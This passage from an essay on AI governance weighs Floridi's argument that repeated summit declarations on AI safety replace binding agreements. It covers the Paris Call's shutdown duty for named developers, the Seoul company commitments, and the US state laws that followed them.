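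- It gives specific responsibilities to identifiable actors.
- It includes some monitoring or reporting.

Floridi considers a text with none of these almost certainly substitutive. He puts most of the well-known AI texts in this category, including UNESCO's recommendation and the New Delhi declaration, but makes a partial exception for the OECD's principles because the OECD already reviews its members.

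The Paris Call of November 2026 goes further than most summit declarations because it gives named developers a duty to be able to shut models down, and its signatories promise to publish some of their test results. But neither it nor the Call for Control commits anyone to a binding agreement by any date.

Floridi does not measure the loss of credibility that his analogy depends on, but he says that evidence that successive declarations have made binding agreements more likely would prove him wrong. No AI safety treaty has followed from the summits, so his argument is the stronger one so far on agreements between states. National law supports him less. The company commitments at Seoul named the firms responsible and set a deadline for publishing frameworks, and within about two years three American states had made frameworks compulsory. The number of declarations may therefore matter less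 than whether any of them gives a particular company something to do by a particular date.
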